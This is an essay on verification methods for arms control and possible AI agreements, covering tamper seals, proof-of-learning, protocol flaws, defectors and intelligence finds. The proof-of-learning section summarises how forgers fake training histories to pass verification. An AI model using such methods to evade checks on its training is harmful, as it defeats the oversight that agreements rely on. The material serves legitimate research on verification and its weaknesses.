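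Neither side would trust a device the other had built, so designers proposed "cut and choose". One side makes several identical devices, and the other picks some to take apart and installs the rest. If one of ten devices were rigged and the inspectors dismantled five at random, the builder would have an even chance of being caught. The method works only if inspectors can recognise what is wrong with a rigged device when they open it, which is much harder with a modern processor than with 1980s electronics.

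### Opening seals at Los Alamos

Roger Johnston ran the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory. His team attacked tamper-indicating seals like the ones inspectors put on drums of uranium. An attacker defeats a seal by getting into the container and leaving the seal looking untouched.

The team defeated every seal it examined. In a press release from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Johnston called the finding "disturbing". The attacks took four minutes on average, and ranged from three seconds to two hours. In most of them the team opened the seal, closed it again and repaired any damage.

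The researchers were surprised that price made almost no difference to how long a seal took to defeat. On average, each extra dollar added less than one second.

An early paper by Johnston and Garcia, *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, covered 94 seals. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reported on 198 more and added new results for seals the team had discussed before. After the team moved to Argonne National Laboratory, *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals* gave the number studied in detail as 244, so the earlier counts presumably overlap. The 244 seals ranged from simple mechanical to sophisticated electronic ones, and the most expensive cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. More than half were in use for critical applications, and about 19 per cent, or some 46 seals, had a role in nuclear safeguards.

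Argonne National Laboratory plotted how quickly one person who had thoroughly practised the attack could defeat each seal, working alone with low-tech methods. The times exclude the work of inventing and rehearsing the attack. These times matter to a company worried about a thief who has a minute alone with a lorry. They would matter far less in a treaty, where the prover may have months between inspections and a whole workshop of people to practise on spare seals. A seal that takes two hours to defeat would then be little better than one that takes four minutes.

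A seal used in nuclear safeguards was not necessarily used by the IAEA, because "safeguards" also covers a country's protection of its own material against thieves and disloyal employees. In that case the building's owner wants the seal to work, whereas under a treaty the owner may be the one attacking it. In *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues urged officials to appreciate this difference fully. They also recommended better seals and "adversarial vulnerability assessments", in which assessors try to beat a device as a real opponent would.

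Perhaps surprisingly, Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory, let its staff publish this work. Johnston and Garcia's paper carries a notice that the laboratory supports researchers' right to publish but doesn't endorse what they write. The published results are largely counts, times and averages, which can warn a buyer without showing a thief how to open a particular model. In September 2006, Johnston explained vulnerability assessments to a joint US–Russian working group on tamper-indicating devices in Moscow (Johnston, *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, 2006). The two governments could evidently discuss how seals fail in general, which is easier than telling a rival about a weakness in the seal on the rival's own warhead container.

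### How the IAEA tests its equipment

Before inspectors start to use a new seal or camera, the IAEA normally has independent specialists look for ways to defeat it. Member states supply much of this expertise through support programmes, often from the same national laboratories that develop safeguards equipment. The agency keeps the detailed findings confidential because the states it inspects could exploit them.

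The agency can also catch a forgery after the event. For its traditional metal seal, it recorded the random scratches on the inside of the cap before use. An inspector later removed the seal and sent it to headquarters in Vienna, where staff compared the scratches with the record and could detect a copy that had looked perfect on the drum. The agency also uses cameras alongside seals, so a prover often has to defeat both.

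Because of this confidentiality, outsiders cannot tell how many devices failed these tests, how badly, or whether the agency ever withdrew one from the field because of a newly found weakness. A state whose laboratory assesses a seal also learns the seal's weaknesses, and may have that seal on its own facilities or an ally's. Using laboratories from several rival states would reduce the risk that a single assessor keeps the best attack to itself.

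### Proving that a model was trained as claimed

An AI agreement might limit what a government may train, so the government would have to show that a training run happened as declared. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to do something similar without special hardware. The method was intended for two commercial uses, settling who owns a stolen model and checking the work of untrusted computers that share a training job.

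Training begins with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what a model does. The computer then repeats one small step a great many times. It takes a batch of examples, works out which change to the weights would reduce the model's errors on them, and moves the weights slightly in that direction:

*W*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₋₁ − *η* · ∇*L*

Here *W*ᵢ stands for the weights after step *i*, ∇*L* (the gradient) is the direction in which the average error rises fastest, and *η* (the learning rate) sets the size of the step.

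The prover saves the weights at regular intervals and records which examples it used in between. To check the claim, the verifier picks some of these intervals, retrains from the earlier weights on the listed examples, and compares the result with the later weights. The two never match exactly because different chips round numbers differently, so the verifier accepts any difference within a threshold, *δ*, fixed in advance.

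Repeating the whole run would cost as much as training, so the verifier checks only a sample. If a fraction *f* of the intervals are fake and the verifier picks *n* of them at random from a long run, the chance of hitting at least one fake is about

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If one interval in ten is fake and the verifier checks 30 at random, the chance of checking at least one fake is about 96 per cent. This calculation is only useful if a fake interval fails when checked.

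Jia and colleagues argued that faking a training history that passes verification would not be worthwhile. A thief who has stolen a finished model has its final weights but not the history that led to them. The analysis found that working backwards from the final weights takes at least as much computation as training forwards, so the thief would save no computation compared with training a model honestly.

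The first attack came five months later. Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, pointed out that the original paper offered no proof of its security claim and showed that a forger doesn't have to work backwards. He can invent a series of saved weights leading from a random start to the stolen model, then make small changes to the training examples until each invented step falls within the threshold. The technique comes from adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes that make a model misclassify them. Zhang and colleagues produced passing proofs with much less computation than the honest training required.

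*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang et al., 2022) reports limits to that attack: the existing forgeries either could not be reproduced or worked only against weakened versions of the protocol, and a verifier could stop them by changing its settings. Fang's team then built forgeries that worked across different settings and needed a fraction of the computation. The team included Jia, one of the protocol's designers, who thus helped publish a more damaging attack on it. This counts as an achievement in academic work, but an engineer who did the same to his government's treaty device might find it harder to get the result released.

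Fang and colleagues also explained why a patch would not be enough. The protocol is secure only if certain assumptions about training hold, and proving them would mean solving open problems in learning theory. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version until researchers understand training better.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) instead assumed a rational attacker, who cheats only when it is profitable, so the verifier only has to make forgery unprofitable rather than impossible. This approach suits a market in computing power, where a cheat is trying to save on electricity, but not a treaty, because a government that wants a forbidden model for military reasons may be willing to accept any penalty the agreement could impose.

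The original threat model has the same weakness. Jia and colleagues counted a forgery as dishonest only if it took less computation than the real training, but a state might be willing to do twice the computation to hide what it had trained. They also assumed that the forger doesn't know the random choices made during the real run, but in a treaty the prover is the one who made them. Their verifier is an honest party who may see the weights and the training data, which no government would show a rival. Like attestation, a proof also covers only what the prover declares.

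Protocols of this kind were still research proposals in 2025 and 2026. Cryptographic proofs of training rely on mathematics rather than on evidence that forgery is difficult in practice. They need so much extra computation that researchers have demonstrated them only on models far smaller than the leading ones.

### Seventeen years in plain sight

Publication doesn't always bring results as quickly as five months. In 1978, the year of the missile protocol, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a method for two computers to confirm each other's identity over a network. A simplified form of its public-key version has three messages. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. Bob returns her number with one of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them. Alice then sends Bob's number back to him. Each has now shown that they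 can read messages encrypted for the person they claim to be.

Gavin Lowe, a computer scientist at Oxford, published the flaw in 1995. Suppose Alice opens a conversation with Mallory, a legitimate but dishonest user of the network. Mallory decrypts her first message, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it on. Bob thinks the message came from Alice and replies with one that contains a new number and that only she can read. Mallory can't open the reply, so he forwards it to Alice. She decrypts it, assumes the number is Mallory's and sends it back to him, as the protocol requires. Mallory passes the number to Bob, who is now convinced that he is talking to Alice.

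Adding Bob's name to his reply is enough to fix the flaw, because Alice will then see that the reply didn't come from Mallory and stop.

The protocol was a standard example in the field, and around 1990 Needham and two colleagues analysed it with a formal logic designed for such protocols without finding Lowe's attack. They were mostly thinking about outsiders who intercept messages, whereas Lowe's attacker is a legitimate participant. In 1996 Lowe showed that a computer program could find the attack by searching through the possible sequences of messages. The lesson applies fairly directly to arms control, because the likely cheats in a treaty are its legitimate participants. Simmons had worked from that assumption since the 1970s.

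### Who was able to look

| Tool | Who could examine it | Who found the flaw | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-counting protocol | Cleared officials and contractors | Simmons, at a weapons laboratory | Found in 1978, published in 1983 |
| Tamper-indicating seals | Buyers of commercial models; officials for some others | Johnston's team, at a weapons laboratory | Major results published by 2002 |
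| Proof-of-learning | Anyone | Academics, later including its designers | Proposed in March 2021, attacked in August 2021 and August 2022 |
| Needham–Schroeder protocol | Anyone | Lowe, at a university | Proposed in 1978, attack published in 1995 |

Access explains most of this pattern. Academics without clearance could not have found the flaw in the missile protocol in 1978 because they had not seen it. Access explains less about who found the flaws in seals. Anyone could buy many of them, yet the team that claimed the most comprehensive study worked at a weapons laboratory. Breaking several hundred seals by hand takes years and involves little new theory, so a laboratory with a nuclear security budget had more reason to pay for it than a university department.

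Simmons published his discovery five years after making it, while Lowe found a flaw in a design that had been public for 17 years. A secret verification device could suffer both delays, because few people would be looking for flaws and anyone who found one might be unable to talk about it.

Besides his clearance, Simmons also had the advantage of not belonging to the team that had designed the cryptography. He saw a flaw that the people who had already approved the protocol had missed. An AI agreement that must keep a device's design secret could copy this arrangement by giving the plans to cleared specialists who didn't help draw them up.

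These discoveries are known only because both weapons laboratories eventually published them. Publication did the United States little harm, because the shell game never went into service and Johnston's averages did not reveal the weaknesses of any particular seal. If the plan had gone ahead, Soviet engineers would have built the signing modules. They would have been as well placed as Simmons to notice the hidden channel, and would have had good reason to use it and keep it secret.

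## What have defectors and dissidents exposed, and how often were they wrong?

Most of what outsiders know about the Soviet biological weapons programme, the largest known violation of an arms control treaty, came from people who left it. Defectors also helped expose Iraq's weapons programmes, and dissidents in Germany and Russia published secrets and suffered greatly for it. In the best-known cases, the main claims were mostly true, though the details were often wrong. The great exception was an Iraqi defector who invented a weapons programme that the US government then used to argue for war. Nobody outside government can calculate an error rate, because intelligence services rarely publish the reports they reject.

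### Sixty-five thousand people and no defector

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, according to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation. The Soviet Union was one of the first members and was already preparing to violate the treaty.

Smithson (2025) recounts in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that a secret decree began the modern Soviet programme in 1971. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov had persuaded the leadership that the latest biotechnology could produce better weapons. In 1973 another decree set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Many of its sites also made medicines and veterinary products, which gave them an innocent reason to own the equipment. President Nixon had closed the American programme in 1969, and the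 records of that decision are now mostly public. The Soviet records are still classified, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*.

The programme grew to 40 or 50 facilities and about 65,000 people, roughly 30,000 of them at Biopreparat. It used genetic engineering to make bacteria that resisted antibiotics, and prepared smallpox and plague for delivery by long-range missiles.

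The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* estimates that even an experienced state would need at least several hundred people to produce nuclear weapons secretly, and that a single leak or defection could be enough to expose the effort. The Soviet biological weapons program employed far more people than that, yet no senior insider reached the West until October 1989, more than 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force.

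Smithson, who has interviewed over 100 of the programme's scientists, says the Soviet authorities kept them quiet by revealing the purpose of their work in stages. Most recruits accepted what looked like ordinary research jobs. Those promoted learned that their work had a military use, but their superiors told them it was only for defence against an American programme. At the next level they learned that the weapons were offensive, and above that they heard about particular weapons. Few knew everything that went on in their own institute.

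Many of the scientists objected to the work but were afraid to resign. They lived in closed cities that did not appear on maps, under constant KGB surveillance, and only a trusted handful could travel abroad. Telling a journalist was pointless because censors read everything before publication.

Western intelligence services had suspicions but little proof. In 1969 the CIA thought the Soviet military was sceptical about biological weapons. By the 1980s American analysts had identified at least seven military sites and concluded, partly from scientific publications, that Soviet researchers were trying to engineer pathogens. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, later said that these estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they often went beyond the evidence. Satellite pictures were of limited use. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, analysts could recognise the bunkers,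 but nothing about the other buildings showed that they housed a weapons factory.

### The anthrax at Sverdlovsk

One accident could have exposed the programme ten years earlier. In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat.

By March 1980 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had accounts from four Soviet sources. The most important was a physician who had spoken with doctors treating the patients. Smithson writes that the symptoms did not fit infection through food or a cut in the skin. The sources described a loud bang at a military complex and the deaths of several reservists who had been inside it. They also said the authorities had kept relatives from attending funerals and had laid fresh asphalt over parts of the complex.

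The sources were right about the place and the kind of disease but less reliable on the details. In 1986 the agency still thought an explosion had probably released ten kilograms of dried anthrax. Smithson puts the leak at about 100 grams and attributes it to a ventilation filter that nobody had replaced.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and a leading campaigner against biological weapons, thought for years that the meat explanation was plausible. Soviet doctors who toured the United States in 1988 argued for it, and he found their case consistent with the medical literature. He could test it properly only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when he took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993.

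Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies, although the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. In 1993 they and American colleagues published evidence that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. Meanwhile Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist on Meselson's team, interviewed survivors and the families of the dead to find out where each victim had been in early April 1979.

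The team then marked these places on a map. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow band about four kilometres long, running south from the military compound. Farther along the same line, animals had died of anthrax in villages up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April. A cloud of spores from the compound could have produced this pattern, which ruled out contaminated meat as the cause. The team published its findings in *Science* in November 1994 and estimated that less than a gram of spores might have been enough.

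Meselson's team published its findings about 14 years after the four sources had pointed to the compound, and two years after President Yeltsin had blamed the military. The team contributed evidence that outsiders could check. A reader who distrusted Meselson could compare the victims' addresses with the wind records, whereas nobody outside the intelligence services could question an anonymous physician. But the team needed permission to enter the city, and the Soviet government would never have given it while the programme was secret.

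### Pasechnik and Alibek

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris while visiting France in October 1989. Wright (2001) writes in the obituary *Vladimir Pasechnik* that Pasechnik described a network of secret laboratories disguised as a commercial organisation. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the programme he revealed was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. He also overturned both governments' belief, noted by Smithson, that a state with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones.

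The British questioned Pasechnik for several years while he lived in a safe house, and the public did not learn his name until well after his escape. The British and American governments first used his information to press Moscow in private.

The Soviet leadership responded by offering visits to sites from which it had removed the evidence. Staff memorised cover stories, and Mikhail Gorbachev approved a plan to resume weapons work once the visitors had gone. British and American experts toured seven sites in 1991, 1993 and 1994 and still found chambers for testing aerosols and explosives, and much stricter containment than the work their hosts described would have needed. Staff at one site told them about research on smallpox. Pasechnik's testimony had given the two governments a reason to ask for the visits, which then supplied evidence that did not depend on his word.

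Yeltsin admitted the violation in January 1992 and promised to close the programme. That September a Russian deputy foreign minister said it had run from 1946 until March 1992, which would mean that the Soviet Union and then Russia had broken the convention for its first 17 years in force.

Ken Alibek defected in the autumn of 1992, after Russia had admitted to the programme, so he did not expose its existence. He had been Biopreparat's deputy director and was one of the few people with access to information about the whole enterprise. In *Biohazard*, he writes that he gave American officials "their first comprehensive picture of our activities." He told them about combinations of different pathogens, factories ready to begin production at short notice, and plans for using the weapons in war. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the defections of 1989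 and 1992 together revealed the programme's full size.

Some of Alibek's listeners didn't believe him. As Smithson recounts, a senior American army scientist called his description of engineered pathogens "sheer fantasy." The Americans reasoned that no army would bother to improve on diseases already as deadly as Ebola. Officials began to accept Alibek's account only after a veteran of the old American weapons programme joined the interviews. Serguei Popov, who had built some of the most advanced Soviet agents, waited eight years in the United States before intelligence officers questioned him. Even then, they asked mostly whether former Soviet sites might help other countries obtain weapons.

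An insider may know exactly what he worked on but only roughly what his colleagues were doing. The CIA and the Department of Defense concluded that Alibek had exaggerated how much the Soviet Union produced, or could produce, each year. When American teams later visited Stepnogorsk, however, they found very large capacity, including ten fermenters of 20,000 litres each.

What these witnesses could know was also limited. Zilinskas points out that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the Politburo and the General Staff made decisions, though scientists picked up some of this from military colleagues in relaxed moments. None of the officers who ran the military side has spoken or written about it, except to deny that the programme existed or was offensive. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have again claimed that the programme was purely defensive.

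Pasechnik stayed in Britain and died in 2001, aged 64. Alibek worked on biological defence in the United States and later spent some years in Kazakhstan, where he was born.

### The engineer who described Iraq's magnets

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear material and weapons programmes so that inspectors could supervise their destruction. Iraq claimed to have no nuclear weapons programme. That spring an Iraqi engineer defected to American forces and told them about a large, undeclared effort to enrich uranium.

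Natural uranium is less than one per cent uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. The engineer described machines called calutrons, which use a powerful magnet to bend a beam of charged uranium particles. Uranium-235 is slightly lighter than the rest, so it curves more tightly and lands in a separate collector. The United States had used calutrons during the Second World War but abandoned them soon afterwards because they needed enormous amounts of electricity for a small yield. Western analysts had mostly been looking for more modern equipment.

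The US government passed the engineer's information to the inspectors. In June 1991 they found and photographed lorries carrying the machinery away from a military site, and in July Iraq declared the enrichment programme. The inspectors corroborated his account within weeks because they already had the right to search and he had described large objects that were hard to hide. American officials kept his name secret.

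### Did Hussein Kamel expose the biological weapons?

Iraq's biological programme had about 500 scientists, engineers and technicians, and was much smaller than the Soviet one. The dates show only partial truth in the common claim that Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, General Hussein Kamel, exposed the programme when he fled to Jordan in August 1995.

The inspectors belonged to the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council had created to deal with Iraq's missiles and chemical and biological weapons. Until mid-1995, Iraq told them it had done only defensive biological research, with a staff of ten. Some inspectors had suspected from the first biological inspection that this was a lie.

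UNSCOM found its best evidence in purchases of growth medium, the nutrient laboratories use to grow bacteria. In autumn 1994 it compared how much growth medium and equipment Iraq had acquired with what Iraq could account for, the Federation of American Scientists reports. In December it asked several governments for sales records. Israel supplied documents showing that a British company, Oxoid, had sold Iraq ten tons in the 1980s, according to JTA, a Jewish news agency.

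The inspectors found 22 tonnes of unused growth medium, but another 20 tonnes had disappeared. Iraq said hospitals had used the missing medium to diagnose patients. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* explains that the inspectors rejected this because Iraqi hospitals could not have used those types and amounts for diagnosis. Iraq also produced documents to support its story, but according to *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, they were forged.

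UNSCOM also interviewed more than 50 Iraqis. It examined Al Hakam, an isolated desert factory that supposedly made animal feed, and found equipment whose design did not suit that purpose. American and allied aircraft had not bombed Al Hakam during the 1991 Gulf War because intelligence analysts had not recognised it as a weapons plant. UNSCOM concluded that it was one, and that Iraq had produced biological weapons. The Iraq Inquiry, a British public investigation into the 2003 war, records that UNSCOM confronted the Iraqi government with its findings in February 1995.

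On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced large quantities of two biological agents at Al Hakam, but it still denied putting them into weapons. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* attributes the admission to the commission's own investigations and "irrefutable evidence." Kamel left Baghdad on 7 August, more than five weeks later, so he cannot have been the reason Iraq admitted the programme existed.

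Kamel's departure did lead Iraq to disclose much more. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), on 4 August Iraq had handed over what it called a complete declaration, which still denied having any weapons, and had threatened to stop cooperating at the end of the month unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions. Within a week of Kamel's departure, Iraq dropped the threat and invited UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, to return. On 17 August officials told him that Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. They blamed Kamel for hiding this from the inspectors and, implausibly, from his own government.

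Three days later an Iraqi general directed Ekéus to a farm that he said belonged to Kamel. The inspectors found boxes containing more than half a million pages in a locked chicken house there. Most concerned the nuclear programme, but papers on chemical weapons helped force Iraq to admit it had made far more of the nerve agent VX than it had declared.

Ekéus was on his way home through Jordan when he met Kamel, after these discoveries. Iraq had therefore told the inspectors about the filled bombs before they heard from the defector. At the time, The Independent gave the most likely explanation, that Baghdad wanted to hand over the information before Kamel did. The inspectors might eventually have proved the weapons' existence without him, since they had already told Iraq in July that its denials were not convincing. But when UN inspectors reviewed their work in 1999, they still treated his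 defection as its dividing line.

Kamel also said in his interview that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons after the war, which the US-led Iraq Survey Group later found to be largely correct. In the years before 2003, American and British leaders often cited his defection as proof that Iraq hid weapons, but rarely mentioned this part of his testimony.

Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996, apparently trusting a promise of pardon, and the regime had him killed within days.

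### Dissidents who told the public

Unlike defectors, dissidents generally publish what they know, so the accused state learns of the disclosure when everyone else does and can often punish the author.

The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany an air force, and Allied inspectors left the country in 1927. In March 1929 the Berlin weekly *Die Weltbühne* published an article by Walter Kreiser, an aviation journalist writing under a pseudonym. He described how the German military was building a secret air arm inside supposedly civilian aviation organisations, and hinted that some of its aircraft were abroad. Germany was in fact training pilots in the Soviet Union. Kreiser drew some of his evidence from the publicly available records of a parliamentary budget committee.

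In November 1931 Germany's highest court convicted Kreiser and his editor, Carl von Ossietzky, of betraying military secrets, and sentenced each to 18 months. The prosecution is some evidence that the article was accurate, since a court would hardly have called invented claims a betrayal of secrets. Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky went to prison, was released under an amnesty in December 1932, and was arrested again within weeks of Hitler taking power. The Nazis held him in concentration camps, where he became gravely ill. He received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 and died under police guard in a Berlin hospital in May 1938. In 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to reopen the case.

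Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the main Soviet institute for developing chemical weapons. His job was to measure traces of the institute's work in the air and water outside and make sure foreign spies could not detect them. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, wrote in the newspaper *Moscow News* that Russia had developed a new class of nerve agents, now known as Novichok, and was continuing the work while its diplomats negotiated a ban on chemical weapons.

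The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature the following January and came into force in 1997, so Russia could not yet have violated it. Mirzayanov had found something closer to a mechanism flaw. The convention bans all chemical weapons, but it uses lists of named chemicals to decide what states must declare and inspectors must check. The Novichok agents weren't on the lists, so a plant that made their ingredients could have escaped routine inspection. Member states added these agents only in 2019, a year after one was used to attack a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England.

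Russian security officers arrested Mirzayanov in October 1992 and charged him with revealing state secrets. The authorities dropped the case in 1994, after protests in Russia and abroad, and he later moved to the United States. His experience is relevant to verification devices as well as chemicals, because the people whose job is to defeat the checks are among the best placed to report flaws, and states have good reason to watch them closely. An AI agreement could try to make such reports safer through whistleblower programmes.

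### Who really found Natanz?

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, held a press conference in Washington. Its spokesman, Alireza Jafarzadeh, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. The group was the political arm of the People's Mujahedin, which the United States then listed as a terrorist organisation.

The announcement was right about both places. Arak was the site of a plant for heavy water, which some reactors use and which can help a state produce plutonium. The group described Natanz as a factory for nuclear fuel. In December the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, used commercial satellite pictures to identify Natanz as a plant for enriching uranium in centrifuges. IAEA inspectors saw the centrifuges in February 2003.

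The group says its information came from its own network inside Iran. American agencies appear to have been watching Natanz already, and several journalists and former officials have said that an intelligence service, usually named as Israel's, gave the group at least some of the material. A service might do this to make a secret public without revealing how it obtained it. No public evidence settles the matter, but if the sceptics are right, one of the most famous disclosures by dissidents was an intelligence leak.

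Building the plant wasn't clearly a violation either, because the rules Iran then accepted required it to give the IAEA details of a new facility only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. After the announcement, inspectors found clearer breaches, including earlier uranium experiments that Iran had not reported.

The exiles have not always been so accurate. In 2015 they claimed that there was another secret enrichment site under a building in Tehran, and showed a photograph that they said was of its heavy door. Outside analysts soon traced the picture to an Iranian company that sold safes. Jafarzadeh continued to make announcements for the group.

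### Curveball and yellow rain

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, applied for asylum in Germany in 1999. He told the German foreign intelligence service that he had helped build laboratories on lorries where Iraq could secretly produce biological weapons. The Germans sent his reports to American military intelligence, which gave him the code name Curveball, but they would not let American officers question him properly.

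His story was plausible because Iraq had hidden biological weapons before, and mobile laboratories would have explained why inspectors hadn't found new factories. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had an active programme, larger and more advanced than before 1991. Secretary of State Colin Powell described the supposed laboratories to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, six weeks before the invasion. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found neither mobile laboratories nor an active biological programme.

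Powell had said he had four sources, but a US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the claim rested almost entirely on Curveball. American military intelligence had already labelled another of the four a fabricator, but the warning did not reach the people who used his reports. The British government made a similar mistake when it claimed that Iraq could launch some chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes. Smithson notes that this claim came from a single uncorroborated source.

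Analysts also had a chance to test the story told by al-Janabi, the source known as Curveball. He said the lorries entered and left a particular warehouse through doors at each end, but satellite photographs showed a wall in the way. Some analysts supposed the wall was a temporary disguise. In 2011 al-Janabi told *The Guardian* that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein. By then he had received asylum and settled in Germany.

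Refugees can also be mistaken without lying. In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins as weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Much of the evidence came from Hmong refugees from Laos, whose people had fought on the American side in the Vietnam War. They said aircraft had released a "yellow rain" and that people had then fallen ill or died. A Laotian pilot who had defected said he had fired chemical rockets, and one American laboratory found fungal toxins in a few samples.

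Meselson again investigated, this time with Thomas Seeley, a bee expert, and other scientists. They found that the yellow spots were full of pollen and that most of the grains had lost their contents, as pollen does when bees digest it. They thought the rain was bee droppings. In Thailand in 1984, some of the team stood under a shower of it as wild honeybees flew out en masse to defecate. British and American military laboratories tested many more samples and could not confirm the poisons.

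American officials who re-interviewed refugees found that many accounts were second-hand or had changed. Earlier interviewers had often looked for victims of chemical attacks, which encouraged people to connect real illnesses and real bombing with the yellow spots. The US government has never withdrawn the accusation, and some researchers still think chemical attacks took place, but the physical evidence offered for them has proved weak.

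Meselson's record in the two disputes shows the risk of trusting a person rather than his evidence. He was probably right about yellow rain when his government was wrong, but during the same years he too readily accepted the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk, about which American intelligence was largely right.

### How much is one report worth?

Readers don't have to put much trust in a researcher who publishes an attack on a chip, because another laboratory can buy the same chip, follow the instructions and see whether the attack works. Repeating an attack also catches mistakes, as it did with the first forgeries against proof-of-learning.

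Investigators cannot replicate a defector's memory of a meeting, so they have to look for evidence that would be unlikely if the story were false, such as a building with unusual air filters or a purchase that the state cannot explain. More specific testimony gives them more to check. Curveball's account of the warehouse was specific enough to check, and it failed, but the analysts did not change their conclusion.

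The value of a report depends on how often people make such reports when nothing is wrong. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a state is cheating. If it is cheating, there is a 40 per cent chance that an insider will report it. If it isn't, there is still a 10 per cent chance of a false report, because some people lie for money or asylum and others are mistaken. After one report, the chance that the state is cheating is

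(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 17%

It may be easier to picture 1,000 such states, of which 50 are cheating and 950 are not.

| What the verifier receives | Cheating states (of 50) | Honest states (of 950) | Chance that a reported state is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report from one source | 20 | 95 | About 17% |
| Reports from two independent sources | 8 | 9.5 | About 46% |

A single report more than triples the verifier's suspicion, but the accusation is still probably false, because far more states are honest and any of them can be falsely accused. A second independent report brings the chance that the state is cheating close to even, which would justify demanding an inspection but hardly a war.

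A second report raises the chance of cheating only if its source is independent. If the second source only heard the first one's story, or if both worked for the same exile group, the chance stays near 17 per cent however many times the claim appears in the files. Physical evidence is usually more informative than another witness. Suppose that after the first report, inspectors look for a trace that they would find in 90 per cent of cheating states and only 1 per cent of honest ones. If they find it, the chance of cheating rises from 17 to about 95 per cent.

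A verifier can conclude little when nobody comes forward. With the same numbers, silence would lower the estimated chance of cheating only from 5 per cent to about 3.4 per cent. In a state like the Soviet Union, where insiders had far less than a 40 per cent chance of getting a report out, silence would barely lower it.

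## What have intelligence services and inspectors found, and why is much of it kept secret?

Satellites, sensors and laboratory samples can expose a violation even if no insider reports it. Between 1983 and 2009 they helped to reveal a Soviet radar, undeclared North Korean plutonium, a Syrian reactor and an Iranian enrichment plant. Most of these projects had run for years before outsiders recognised them. Inspectors reported their discoveries within months, but intelligence services sometimes waited much longer, to protect their sources or because they feared how other states would react.

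### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. A radar that can warn of an attack may also help guide interceptors, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. Around 1980 the Soviet Union began building one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory.

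American satellites photographed the site in the summer of 1983. The treaty did not allow for inspectors, but it banned each side from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately hiding things from them. The radar violated the treaty because of where it stood and which way it faced, and Soviet engineers could not disguise either in a building many storeys high.

The discovery reached the press within weeks. In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that the radar was almost certainly a violation. His statement revealed little secret information, since Moscow already knew that American satellites photographed its territory. The Soviet government replied that the radar would track objects in space, a permitted use that photographs could not disprove. It let American congressmen tour the unfinished buildings in 1987 and admitted the violation in October 1989, six years after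 the discovery.

### Dating North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under a full safeguards agreement until 1992. In May of that year it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single run in 1990, far less than the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

IAEA inspectors wiped cloths over the equipment at the Yongbyon nuclear site, and laboratories analysed the particles that stuck to them. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount present later shows how long ago the separation took place. If *R* is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the time in years is

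*t* = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + *R*)

A ratio of 5 per cent means that about one year has passed since the plutonium was separated, and 10 per cent means about two. The samples gave several different ages, which pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all the samples should have given the same age.

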